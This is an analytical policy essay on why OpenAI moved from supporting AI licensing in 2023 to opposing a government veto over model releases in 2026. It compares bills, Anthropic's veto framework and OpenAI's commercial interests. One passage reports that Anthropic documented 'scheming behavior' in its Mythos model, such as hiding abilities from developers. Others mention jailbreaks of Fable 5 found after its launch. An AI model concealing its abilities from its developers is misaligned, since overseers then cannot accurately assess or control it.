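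This is stronger than the audit in OpenAI's blueprint, which would mainly check whether a company had followed the law and its own policy. Weighing benefits against harms also resembles the safety review Gary Marcus wanted in 2023. But a developer could release a model despite a bad audit. Bullock found it unclear whether a company would have to act on an auditor's recommendations, and wanted Congress to give CAISI clear power to enforce them.

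Obernolte and Trahan's draft was weaker on government testing than OpenAI's blueprint. It would set up only a voluntary testing programme, so it gave Altman little reason to worry about approvals.

The draft's preemption clause drew more criticism. It would stop states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models for three years, though they could still regulate what companies did with a model after deployment. The Future of Privacy Forum considered this far narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but warned that many laws affect both development and use. A rule about chatbots, for example, might require a company to change how it trains the underlying model. Bullock thought that replacing the three state safety laws with a robust federal version would be a very reasonable compromise, but that a court would probably apply the clause to other laws too. He considered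 the draft's safety provisions the best federal proposal so far, but concluded that the draft as written would do more harm than good.

House Democrats' Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy rejected the GAAIA discussion draft on the day of its release, saying in *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that it did not "meet the enormity of the moment". Some in the industry also opposed the draft, and many observers doubted it would get out of committee, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*.

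### Which approval proposals were live in June 2026

Rozen reported that Altman would argue against "proposals" for government approval but did not name any. The closest match in Congress was the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025), a bill by the senators behind the 2023 licensing framework. It would bar anyone from releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations without taking part in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The department could demand the model's code, training data and weights. Breaking the rules would cost at least $1 million a day.

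The bill did not require models to pass the tests, or even require the department to finish them before release, so it was closer to mandatory evaluation than to release approval. But the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, including recommendations on licensing. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation. A developer could reasonably see the bill as a first step towards licensing.

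Mythos gave the bill new relevance. An opinion article in The Washington Times (2026) argued in May that the bill's definition of "scheming behavior", such as hiding abilities from developers, closely matched conduct that Anthropic had documented in Mythos. Still, the bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025, and the committee's chair, Ted Cruz, had invited Altman to condemn prior approval in May 2025.

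| Proposal | Status when Altman visited | Testing before release | Government power to refuse release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassett's comparison with drug approval | A remark from 6 May that the signed order did not follow | Compulsory | Implied |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed on 2 June | Voluntary | None |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | In committee since September 2025 | Compulsory participation in a federal programme | None based on test results, but licensing could follow |
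| Obernolte and Trahan's draft | One day from publication | Voluntary government testing, with compulsory audits | None |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Dated 2 June | Compulsory once CAISI was ready | None |

Altman was mostly lobbying against what Congress might do next. None of the written proposals in the table would have let the government block a model's release because it did badly in a test. Compulsory testing was a realistic prospect, since the senators' bill was pending and outside groups wanted Congress to make Trump's review mandatory. A government veto over releases was a more distant prospect, but the White House had been considering one only a month earlier, and negotiators could add one to a bill.

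### How far the setting explains the request

In 2023 Altman could call for AI licensing at little political risk. The senators were friendly, nobody had drafted a bill, and he was talking about models that did not exist. If he had made the same request in 2026, lawmakers might have written it into a bill that applied to OpenAI's next release. This change explains well why he spent part of his visit arguing against approvals.

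Events in Washington explain Altman's change of mind less well. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, eleven months before Anthropic announced Mythos, he called a heavy-handed approval process disastrous. Senator Schatz said there that he did not think anybody was proposing European-style preapproval, and the administration was removing rules at the time. Altman therefore cannot have turned against approvals because they were about to happen.

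The arrival of the Trump administration is a more plausible explanation for Altman's change of position. He first disowned his agency proposal in public three months after the inauguration, and he had reason to echo the administration's views because he wanted the government's help with chips and electricity. But the timing also fits his own explanation, that he had learned more about how government works. He could have learned this under Biden and mentioned it only when an interviewer asked.

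There is no sign that Altman warmed to approvals in May 2026, when Hassett was promoting them, as he might have if he had simply been following the White House. But the idea lasted only a few weeks, and the order Trump signed ruled out licensing. By the time Altman reached Capitol Hill, OpenAI and the White House agreed about a veto.

OpenAI and the president disagreed about whether testing should be compulsory, so deference to him cannot explain that part of the blueprint. The politics of preemption might explain it. The Senate's 99 to 1 vote had shown that Congress would not block state AI laws without getting something in return, and any new attempt would need Democratic votes. A company that wanted one national law therefore had to offer some federal rules, and OpenAI could accept a compulsory test without a veto.

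## Do the stated reasons for opposing release approvals hold up?

Altman and OpenAI have given five main reasons for opposing release approvals. The first, which comes mainly from Altman's Senate testimony in May 2025, is that approvals would slow releases and cause the United States to lose its lead. OpenAI gave the other four in the June 2026 blueprint, in no more than a few sentences each. It said that developers and society learn what to fix by seeing models in use, that the government does not yet have the staff to judge models, that several evaluators are better than one gatekeeper, and that developers should stay responsible for their own decisions.

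OpenAI also accepted a compulsory government test before release, so any general objection to pre-release testing would apply to its own plan. A good argument against a veto has to show what goes wrong when the government can block a release based on the result.

### Anthropic's proposal for a veto

OpenAI's rival Anthropic published a detailed proposal for a veto on 10 June 2026, a week after Altman's meetings on Capitol Hill. In an accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers design them badly.

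He based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A qualified third party would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If a model posed unacceptable risks, the government could block or reverse its release.

The rules in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Each company would publish a risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would get access to the company's best models and publish a review of the report.

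A government agency could then step in if the company skipped a required report or evaluation, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, if the evaluator had too little time or access, or if the assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to release more models until it fixed the problem, and in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

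Anthropic also listed limits on this power that legislators could combine. The agency might have to go to court for every remedy, with temporary orders for imminent dangers. The law might let the agency act only on the four grounds, not on officials' own view of a model's risk. The agency would have to treat models of equal ability alike, and a developer could ask for fast judicial review.

Anthropic's framework is looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers on a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, a company would not have to wait for the AI regulator's consent to each release, but the regulator would have the power to object. Anthropic presented even that power as a set of options and said policymakers could start with a lighter version.

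One argument for a power of this kind is that most of the people a dangerous model might harm are neither its developer nor its customers, so the developer collects the revenue while other people bear most of the risk. Paying damages afterward cannot undo a harm such as a pandemic. A developer that holds back a model voluntarily may also lose business to one that doesn't. Only a government can impose a legal bar, which applies to all the developer's American rivals at once.

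### Delay and the American lead

Protecting the American lead is a reason to oppose a veto only if the veto causes long delays, foreign companies keep releasing models in the meantime, and losing users and influence to them does more harm than the veto prevents. Altman made parts of this argument to the Senate in 2025, when he joked about features "not available in the EU". OpenAI made a related complaint in June 2026, when it had to limit access to GPT-5.6. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said that such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computer systems.

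Much of the delay would come from testing, which OpenAI's blueprint would already require. A veto is meant to extend the delay if the model does badly in testing. Congress could prevent a slow agency from adding to the delay by setting a deadline for objections.

The delays the government caused in the summer of 2026 were fairly short. GPT-5.6 spent 13 days in limited preview, from 26 June to 9 July, the public launch date reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic's Fable 5 was under restrictions for 18 days. But if a company releases a major model every six weeks, 13 days is almost a third of the time between releases, so the company has good reason to mind.

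A veto on release would not necessarily erode the country's lead in AI, because the developer could still train its next model and use the blocked one in its own research. The country could fall behind if its companies needed revenue from the blocked model to pay for computing power. A delay of a year might cause that, but a delay of two or three weeks seems unlikely to.

### What drug and aircraft approval suggest

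Drug regulation shows that delays of a year or more are possible. Amodei wrote that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline in both the United States and Europe. He wants governments to shorten that time before AI-designed drugs overload the system. In the same essay, he asks for looser approval of drugs and stricter control of AI. He argues that AI may make new drugs safer and more predictable, while AI itself brings dangers that nobody has handled before.

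Clinical trials take up most of those years. The Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on a standard application for a novel drug within ten months of accepting it, and on a priority application within six. OpenAI makes about four major releases in six months. Testing an AI model can be much quicker than testing a drug, because testers don't have to wait for a disease to progress, but a review as long as the agency's would still be ruinous for a frontier developer.

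Regulators also have a reason to be slow. An official who approves a dangerous product may have to explain it to Congress, while the people who would have benefited from a delayed product often never find out what they missed. Officials at an AI agency would face the same pressure.

A regulator with a veto can also be too lenient. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX after delegating much of the work to Boeing employees, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The veto failed because the FAA relied too heavily on Boeing, but the agency's power to withdraw an approved product was still useful, because it let the FAA ground the aircraft for 20 months after the crashes. CAISI would not have that power under OpenAI's blueprint.

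Both comparisons probably make AI approval look more workable than it would be. Aviation regulators can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards, and a certified aircraft stays in production for years. An AI agency would have to write its standards while the product changed every few weeks.

### Learning from release

OpenAI asked that CAISI's evaluations allow iterative deployment, which Altman had defended to the Senate in 2023. The argument for it depends on users finding faults that tests miss, and on developers correcting them before they do serious damage. A vetoed model would not reach the users who could find its faults.

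Use does reveal things that tests miss. Before Anthropic launched Fable 5, the company, the American and British governments and several outside organisations spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, or ways around its safeguards. None of them found one that worked broadly, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). After the launch, officials came to believe that somebody had found a narrower one.

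The weaker assumption is that developers can correct the problems they learn about from releasing a model. If a jailbreak helps users find flaws in software, the developer can close it and software companies can patch the flaws, but closing a jailbreak does nothing about a contagious pathogen that somebody has already made with it. Amodei noted that attackers have a strong advantage over defenders in biology. A developer also cannot correct a model after thieves have copied it, or after publishing it for anyone to download.

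But developers can learn a good deal from a small release. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to about 20 partners, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and planned to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards were blocking legitimate work. Congress could exempt previews and apply a veto only to wider releases, much as drug companies test a medicine on volunteers before asking to sell it. A preview with 20 partners would miss some problems that millions of users would find, but it would also be much less likely to give a terrorist access to the model.

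A veto could also delay repairs. If every new version needed approval, a developer might have to leave a known weakness open while officials reviewed the fix. Anthropic offered a possible solution in its rules on publishing safety documents. A company would need a new document only if a model was materially more capable than the company's earlier models or had materially weaker safeguards. If a veto used the same test, a developer could strengthen its safeguards without seeking approval.

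Chris Lehane of OpenAI compared AI with the car in June 2026. Cars are a good example of a society learning from use, but many people died in the process. American road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925, according to the AI company Imbue, and features such as seat belts and padded dashboards entered the federal standard only in the 1960s. The country could learn slowly because a single crash rarely killed more than a few people. It might not be able to do so with an engineered pathogen, which could kill far more people at once.

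Current US car regulation does give OpenAI some support. A manufacturer can sell a new car without government approval once it certifies that the car meets federal safety standards. But those standards are binding, and the government can order a recall. OpenAI's blueprint sets no standard that models must meet and doesn't provide for recalls, so similar rules for AI would be considerably stricter than those OpenAI proposed.

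### Can the government judge a model?

In its blueprint, OpenAI asked policymakers to build up CAISI first and then gradually give it new responsibilities. An agency that understands models poorly will block some safe ones and let some dangerous ones through. A mistaken veto also does more damage than mistaken advice, because the developer has to obey a veto.

There is plenty of evidence that CAISI was not ready to hold a veto over releases in June 2026. Axios reported that when CAISI tested GPT-5.6, OpenAI sent technical experts to stay in Washington and answer questions, which suggests that the testers relied on the company whose model they were testing. The Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed methods even for evaluating cyber, chemical and biological abilities. The problem extends beyond CAISI. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues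 warned that lawyers may propose AI rules that are technically impossible, while computer scientists may propose rules that are illegal.

Lack of capacity is a reason to wait, though, and OpenAI treated it that way when it proposed that compulsory testing begin once CAISI was ready. It could have proposed the same for a veto, but it ruled one out even for a CAISI with all the expertise it needed, so its objection must rest on something else. OpenAI also wrote that CAISI should be able to take on new responsibilities as risks became clearer, which leaves some room for OpenAI to change its position.

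Congress could create a veto that took effect only once CAISI met a published standard of readiness. This would fit what LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, calls radical optionality, in which governments avoid overregulating for now but quickly build the institutions and legal authority they may need later. However, companies that disliked the veto would have a reason to keep CAISI small, and might stop asking Congress to fund it.

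### Several evaluators and responsible developers

OpenAI wanted "multiple sources of expertise rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Several teams will find more faults than one, which is a reason to have many testers, but a single agency could still hold a veto and act on what they find. Under Anthropic's framework, independent evaluators would carry out the assessments and an agency would act on them, so the government would not need a monopoly on expertise.

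To stop companies shopping around for a lenient evaluator, Anthropic suggested that agencies rate the evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones to developers at random.

The argument about responsibility is that a company with government approval will take less care and will point to the approval when something goes wrong. Legislators can deal with much of this, for example by adopting Anthropic's proposal that compliance with federal rules should not in itself give a company immunity or a presumption against liability. Engineers might still take less care because they expect an outside check, but that could also happen under OpenAI's compulsory evaluation. A company could cite a favourable CAISI report in court almost as easily as an approval.

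### Would a bad report be enough?

Without a veto, OpenAI's plan depends on publicity and liability to restrain a developer. These would fail in the following hypothetical case. Suppose CAISI finds a model's safeguards inadequate, and fixing them would take three weeks and cost the developer $300 million in lost business. Releasing the model unchanged would cost it $100 million, because some customers would read the report and leave. Releasing it would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster that does $100 billion of damage, of which the company could pay $10 billion before going bankrupt.

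The company's expected bill for a disaster is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million. Releasing the model therefore costs it $200 million in all, and waiting costs $300 million, so it would release the model if it cared only about money. But the expected damage to everybody is 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion, which is more than three times the cost of waiting. If the bad report drove away $250 million of business instead, publicity would be enough to make the company wait.

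Customers might not punish a company much for a bad report. They avoid a model that makes mistakes, because the mistakes hurt them, but weak protection against misuse mostly hurts other people. Some customers even prefer weak protection. Anthropic said many users had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad.

Companies do sometimes hold back for other reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But holding back is harder when a competitor is about to release something similar. Each developer may then release a model it would have held back if the others had agreed to do the same. Publishing a report does not remove that problem, while a veto removes it among American companies but not between them and foreign ones.

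### Objections from outside OpenAI

People with no model to sell have also argued against licensing, and some of their reasons are better than OpenAI's.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan regard AI as a "normal technology". In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, written before Trump signed his June order, they opposed what they called extraordinary interventions. They considered an intervention more extraordinary if it acts on harms that have not happened yet, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They rated voluntary testing low on this scale and licensing much higher.

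They also doubted that it would work. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The Council on Foreign Relations similarly noted that researchers had reproduced Mythos's way of reasoning about software flaws with open-weight models, which anyone can download. To restrict a capability for more than a few months, a government would have to keep extending its control, first to open-weight models and perhaps eventually to the movement of researchers.

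Kapoor and Narayanan pointed to encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For AI they preferred resilience, meaning defences that work whichever model an attacker uses, such as finding flaws in the computer systems of hospitals and power grids, and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

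This is a strong argument against relying on a veto alone. It is a weaker argument that a veto would be useless, because a delay of a few months would give software companies time to patch many flaws. A few months would help less in biology, where stockpiles and surveillance systems take years to build, as Anthropic noted in its resilience plans. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that restricting access might help in the short run and that the government had been slow to invest in resilience. A veto power that Congress enacted and courts could review would at least not bypass normal lawmaking.

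Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, objected that nobody had voted to give the government a veto over releases. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he wrote that Trump's voluntary testing scheme had become compulsory licensing in practice. He added that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a licence. The government's cyber benchmarks are secret, which adds to the uncertainty. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, agreed that the scheme amounted to licensing. A White House official denied it, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted".

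Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 supports Ball. The company received the government's order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic replied that the reported jailbreak had turned up only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It said that applying the same standard to everybody would essentially halt all new frontier releases. In the same statement, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law with a fair and transparent process.

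Supporters of a veto can say that officials will block models anyway, so Congress should at least make them follow rules. Opponents can reply that officials who misuse improvised powers would also misuse powers granted by Congress. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that an AI version of the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies that were out of political favour, and that the risk was especially high for a product that can produce speech. Anthropic's proposed limits on the agency would help, but a hostile administration could bypass them with export controls unless Congress restricted those as well.

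The risk of political abuse is probably the best reason to hesitate over a veto, but OpenAI did not mention it in the blueprint. OpenAI was negotiating with the administration and perhaps did not want to say that administration officials might abuse their power.

Ball's alternative is to regulate companies instead of models, which he and Ramakrishnan proposed for large developers in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). In his 2026 essay, according to a summary by SmarterX, Ball suggested having government-certified auditors check whether each company follows its own published safety framework. This would avoid a decision on every release, but it would do little about a company whose framework was weak.

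Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, also thought release was the wrong moment for a check. She told Axios (*Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, 2026) that there would be heavy pressure to grant approvals quickly at that point, and that a model could leak or be misused inside the company before release. She suggested assessing each company's most capable models about once a quarter. Her objection applies to OpenAI's compulsory pre-release test as much as to a veto, although OpenAI also proposed periodic assessments of internal models. Regular assessments are compatible with a veto, and Anthropic's framework includes both.

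### Which reasons already applied in 2023

| Reason | In 2023 | By June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay and the American lead | Altman warned the Senate that an agency might let China overtake American companies | Releases were frequent, so a slow review would hold up more of them |
| Learning from release | Altman defended iterative deployment at the same hearing | Models could do more damage, so mistakes would cost more |
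| Lack of government capacity | The government had no centre for testing frontier models at the time of the hearing | CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations but was small and short of money |
| Several evaluators | Altman wanted independent auditors as well as a licensing agency | Little had changed |
| Developers' responsibility | OpenAI already had a safety board to review its most capable models | Little had changed |

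Altman could have given all five reasons in 2023, and he raised the first two at the hearing where he asked for a licensing agency. So none of them alone explains why he later opposed a veto. He may have given them more weight later, as his remark at TED about learning how government works suggests.

Lack of capacity was a much better argument in 2023, when an agency would have had to start from nothing. Amodei took that view at the time because he thought the risks were too poorly understood for binding rules. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, and he asked for a veto only once he thought the dangers were clear. Altman, by contrast, wanted licensing when nobody had standard tests for dangerous abilities, and by the time the government was regularly testing frontier models, OpenAI opposed letting it act on the results.

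## How much do OpenAI's commercial interests explain?

In 2023, Altman could already have made every argument against a veto, so critics have looked to OpenAI's business to explain why his position changed. In 2023 they said a licence would protect OpenAI from competitors, and in 2026 they said the company was resisting rules that could delay its products and cut its profits. Both accusations of self-interest could be true, since a company's interests change. But self-interest can be made to fit almost any position afterwards, so it explains the change only if OpenAI's business gave it reason to want a licence in 2023 and to oppose a veto in 2026.

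### The charge in 2023

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of its own regulator or shapes the rules to suit itself. In the week of Altman's testimony, The Verge collected several complaints about regulatory capture. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said that regulation "invariably favours incumbents". Clem Delangue, who runs the AI start-up Hugging Face, compared a licence to train models to a licence to write code, and thought licensing would concentrate power in a few companies. Both men ran smaller AI companies, so they had their own commercial reasons to object.

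An essay on the economics site Econlib explained how OpenAI might benefit from licensing. The company had to keep improving ChatGPT to stay ahead, which was expensive, and its investors expected high returns. Licensing would protect those returns at lower cost, because the government would limit how many firms could enter the market. Any profit-seeking company would have this incentive, so the argument works even if Altman was sincere.

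Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, worried that licensing would be a "superficial checkbox exercise" that let companies carry on as before without facing real liability. Gary Marcus had made the same complaint at the hearing, and had also warned that licensing could keep out start-ups. The two complaints can both be right if the paperwork does nothing for safety but costs more than a start-up can afford.

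According to DP Tribune, Altman replied that "regulatory capture is bad" and that the rules should exempt models below the threshold. He had proposed the same exemptions to the Senate. Hedger, a critic quoted in the same article, accepted that Altman's motives might be "purely noble" but expected companies large enough to comply, such as IBM, to take advantage of a licensing system anyway. Altman's exemptions only partly addressed this concern, because their value to a small company depended on a threshold he never set.

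### The charge in 2026

When Altman visited Washington in June 2026, Rozen, a reporter, observed that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed the release of new models or made companies change their products. Rozen was commenting on the whole industry, not accusing Altman.

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wrote that OpenAI was lobbying Congress "to stymie regulation". It also quoted a description of an OpenAI policy blueprint as "a sophisticated exercise in corporate reputation management". A month before Altman's visit, jeanne-s argued that OpenAI opposed or weakened every binding rule as it came up, while its leaders gave money to politicians who would block such rules. The donations included $1 million from Altman to Trump's inaugural fund.

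OpenAI gave a general reply on 1 June in a company post, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026). It said it supported thoughtful regulation and rigorous testing, and that people should judge its policy views by its public statements and actions.

### OpenAI's business at the two dates

In spring 2023 a share sale reportedly valued OpenAI at a little under $30 billion. A nonprofit controlled the company and capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the earliest backers. Microsoft's large stake came up at the Senate hearing, according to GeekWire (2023). Altman told Senator Kennedy there that he owned no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for his health insurance.

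In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its commercial arm as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a stated public mission as well as its shareholders. The nonprofit kept control and about a quarter of the shares, but the restructuring removed the cap on investors' profits. jeanne-s says commercial pressure dismantled a structure designed to resist it. That is a fair description of the cap's removal, but it overstates the change to the nonprofit, which still appoints the company's board.

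OpenAI's business was much larger by then. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025. ABC News' *OpenAI, company behind ChatGPT, files for IPO* (2026) puts the company's March 2026 valuation at $852 billion, almost 30 times the 2023 figure.

On 8 June, five days after Altman's meetings on Capitol Hill, OpenAI confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026). The Business Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after rival Anthropic* (2026) reported that OpenAI was aiming for a valuation of up to $1 trillion, might list as early as September, and faced growing competition from Anthropic and Google.

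A company in that position has good reason to dislike a veto. Investors value revenue they can forecast, and OpenAI's revenue would be harder to forecast if an agency could block its main product. If the prospect of a veto lowered an $852 billion valuation by 1%, shareholders would lose about $8.5 billion.

OpenAI spent far less than that on federal lobbying, although its spending grew quickly. The company disclosed $260,000 for all of 2023. It spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), and $1.2 million in the second, according to Quartz (2026). Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter, Fortune (2026) reported.

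These figures show that OpenAI cared more about Washington than it had in 2023, but not what it wanted there. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both quarters, with $1.6 million and then $1.97 million, and in June it published a proposal for a government veto. OpenAI was also asking for a larger CAISI budget and compulsory testing, so the Revolving Door Project had no basis for treating all of OpenAI's lobbying as an attempt to stop regulation.

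### Leading the Future

Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with $100 million in planned funding to support AI-friendly politicians in both parties. Its main goal is a single federal framework that overrides stricter state rules, according to Citation Needed's spending tracker, *Leading the Future*. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, also campaigns for this and does not have to disclose its donors.

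The lead committee raised $75.1 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $50 million between them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in September 2025.

Leading the Future had said the Brockmans would give another $25 million in early 2026, but they did not. The group's first-quarter report, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), shows $25 million in receipts, all from Andreessen's and Horowitz's donations that February. Stan (2026) reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* that Brockman told OpenAI staff in June that he had no plans to give more and felt "terrible" that the group had become such a distraction.

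Leading the Future's biggest fight was against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act who was running for Congress. It spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic donated to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the money not be used on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

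In its 1 June post, OpenAI said it had never given money to a super PAC or a candidate, that Brockman's donations were personal, and that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations". Transformer reported in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* that employees had pushed for such a statement at a tense meeting with Chris Lehane in May. Lovely (2026) reported in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, previewed the post for staff on the day it came out.

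The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, accused OpenAI of "outright lies" about its part in creating the network. Lehane had advised on setting it up. People in AI policy also believed he had picked one of its two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer that OpenAI was one of his four funders and that the "corporate funders all have a say".

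OpenAI and Leading the Future both denied that OpenAI had given any money. The super PACs' disclosed donations support the denials, because the $25 million came from the Brockmans, not OpenAI. Build American AI's donors are secret, so outsiders cannot check Leamer's claim directly. He also said that Leading the Future funded his group, so he may have been counting Brockman's donation as OpenAI's.

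Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist quoted by the newsletter Obsolete, said that congressional offices routinely described Leading the Future's wishes as OpenAI's because OpenAI executives funded the group. If he is right, the company could gain influence from the donations without taking responsibility for how the group spent them.

But OpenAI and Leading the Future did not always agree. Leading the Future opposed Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, although OpenAI's blueprint treated the act as a model for Congress. The group later endorsed the act, and Build American AI endorsed Illinois's SB 315 after OpenAI did. Another group backed by Andreessen Horowitz opposed both measures. Transformer suggested that Leading the Future was struggling to please two sets of backers whose views were diverging.

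Brockman's donation is good evidence that OpenAI's president wanted light regulation, but weaker evidence of why Altman opposed release approvals. Altman did not make the donation, and the group that received it fought mainly over state laws.

### What profit alone would predict

The table compares what a company interested only in profit would probably have wanted with what Altman and OpenAI requested.

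| Date and subject | What profit alone would favour | What Altman or OpenAI requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, coverage | A threshold low enough to catch competitors soon | An unspecified threshold, with lighter rules for smaller companies and open-source models |
| 2023, existing products | No new burden | No licences for the models of the day |
| 2023, penalties | A licence that leading companies could easily keep | An agency able to put a company out of business |
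| 2026, release | No government veto | No government veto |
| 2026, testing | Voluntary testing | Compulsory evaluation once CAISI was ready, with published findings |
| 2026, audits | None, or auditors the company chooses | Yearly audits by an auditor the company chooses and pays |
| 2026, state laws | Preemption, with few federal duties in return | Preemption, with several federal duties in return |

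Altman's 2023 request for licensing only partly fits the charge of regulatory capture. Licensing might eventually have restrained start-ups and open-source developers, but it would have done little to stop Google, which could afford the lawyers and safety staff needed to comply. It would also have given officials the power to close OpenAI, which is a strange request from a company that mainly wanted protection from competitors.

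A better commercial explanation is that the request had little downside for OpenAI. Altman won the senators' goodwill immediately, while any harm to the company would come years later, if at all. OpenAI resisted regulation that was closer, as it did with the EU's AI Act in 2022 and California's SB 1047 in 2024. A tendency to welcome rules only when they were distant explains the company's record up to 2025 better than a plan to shut out competitors does.

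OpenAI's commercial interests explain less of its position in June 2026, when it asked for federal requirements that Congress could have enacted within months. Compulsory evaluation would take up engineers' time, force OpenAI to publish the government's criticisms of its models and delay releases, at most until the statutory deadline. A company that cared only about short-term profit would have asked to keep testing voluntary, as OpenAI had done in 2025.

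But these costs were smaller than they look. State laws already imposed most of the duties or soon would, and the main new duty, government evaluation, would not begin until CAISI was ready. OpenAI could also afford the costs. Suppose evaluations and audits cost a developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 10% for one with $200 million.

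This revives the 2023 complaint that regulation favours large companies, but the blueprint limited the problem by exempting weaker models and smaller developers. The burden would be heaviest for a company with a frontier model but little revenue, and few such companies exist because frontier models are expensive to build. Google and Anthropic, the competitors OpenAI had most reason to worry about, could afford to comply as easily as OpenAI.

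OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to accept some regulation. Preemption would spare it from complying with many different state laws. It also needed to keep its researchers, who were scarce and could easily find other jobs. Some of them were openly unhappy with its politics. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to a super PAC created partly to oppose the network Brockman was funding. After employees complained about OpenAI's support for SB 3444, the liability bill, the company withdrew that support and endorsed the much stronger SB 315.

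A commercial account with enough reasons like these can explain the whole blueprint, but it would also explain almost any other blueprint, including one with more or less regulation.

### A comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic faced many of the same commercial pressures. It sold similar products to similar customers, and it filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week before OpenAI did. Yet on 10 June it published a framework that would let the government block its releases. The interests that all frontier developers share therefore cannot by themselves explain OpenAI's opposition to a veto.

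The two companies' interests differed in some ways. Anthropic was already holding Mythos back from the public, so a legal veto would have restricted it less at that moment and could have stopped a competitor from releasing a similar model first. Proposing a veto would also strengthen its reputation for caution. These differences may explain some of the gap between the companies' positions, but their leaders may also have disagreed about how dangerous the models were and how far to trust the government.

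### Timing and Altman's own reasons

OpenAI's restructuring and its stock market filing both came after Altman disowned the idea of a licensing agency at TED in April 2025, so neither event can have caused his change of mind. Plans for them might have, since the company had announced in December 2024 that it intended to restructure. At the end of March 2025, less than two weeks before the TED interview, it announced a funding round that valued it at $300 billion, about ten times its value when Altman first testified. By then, a regulator able to close the company would have put far more of investors' money at risk. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but Trump had also returned to office that January, and OpenAI's value had been rising for two years.

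Altman's personal finances don't settle the question either. Forbes put his net worth at $3.4 billion in July 2026, as the Revolving Door Project noted. He reportedly received no shares in OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, so he did not stand to profit from the company's success as a typical founder would. But a chief executive without shares can still want his company to succeed for the sake of power, reputation or its mission.

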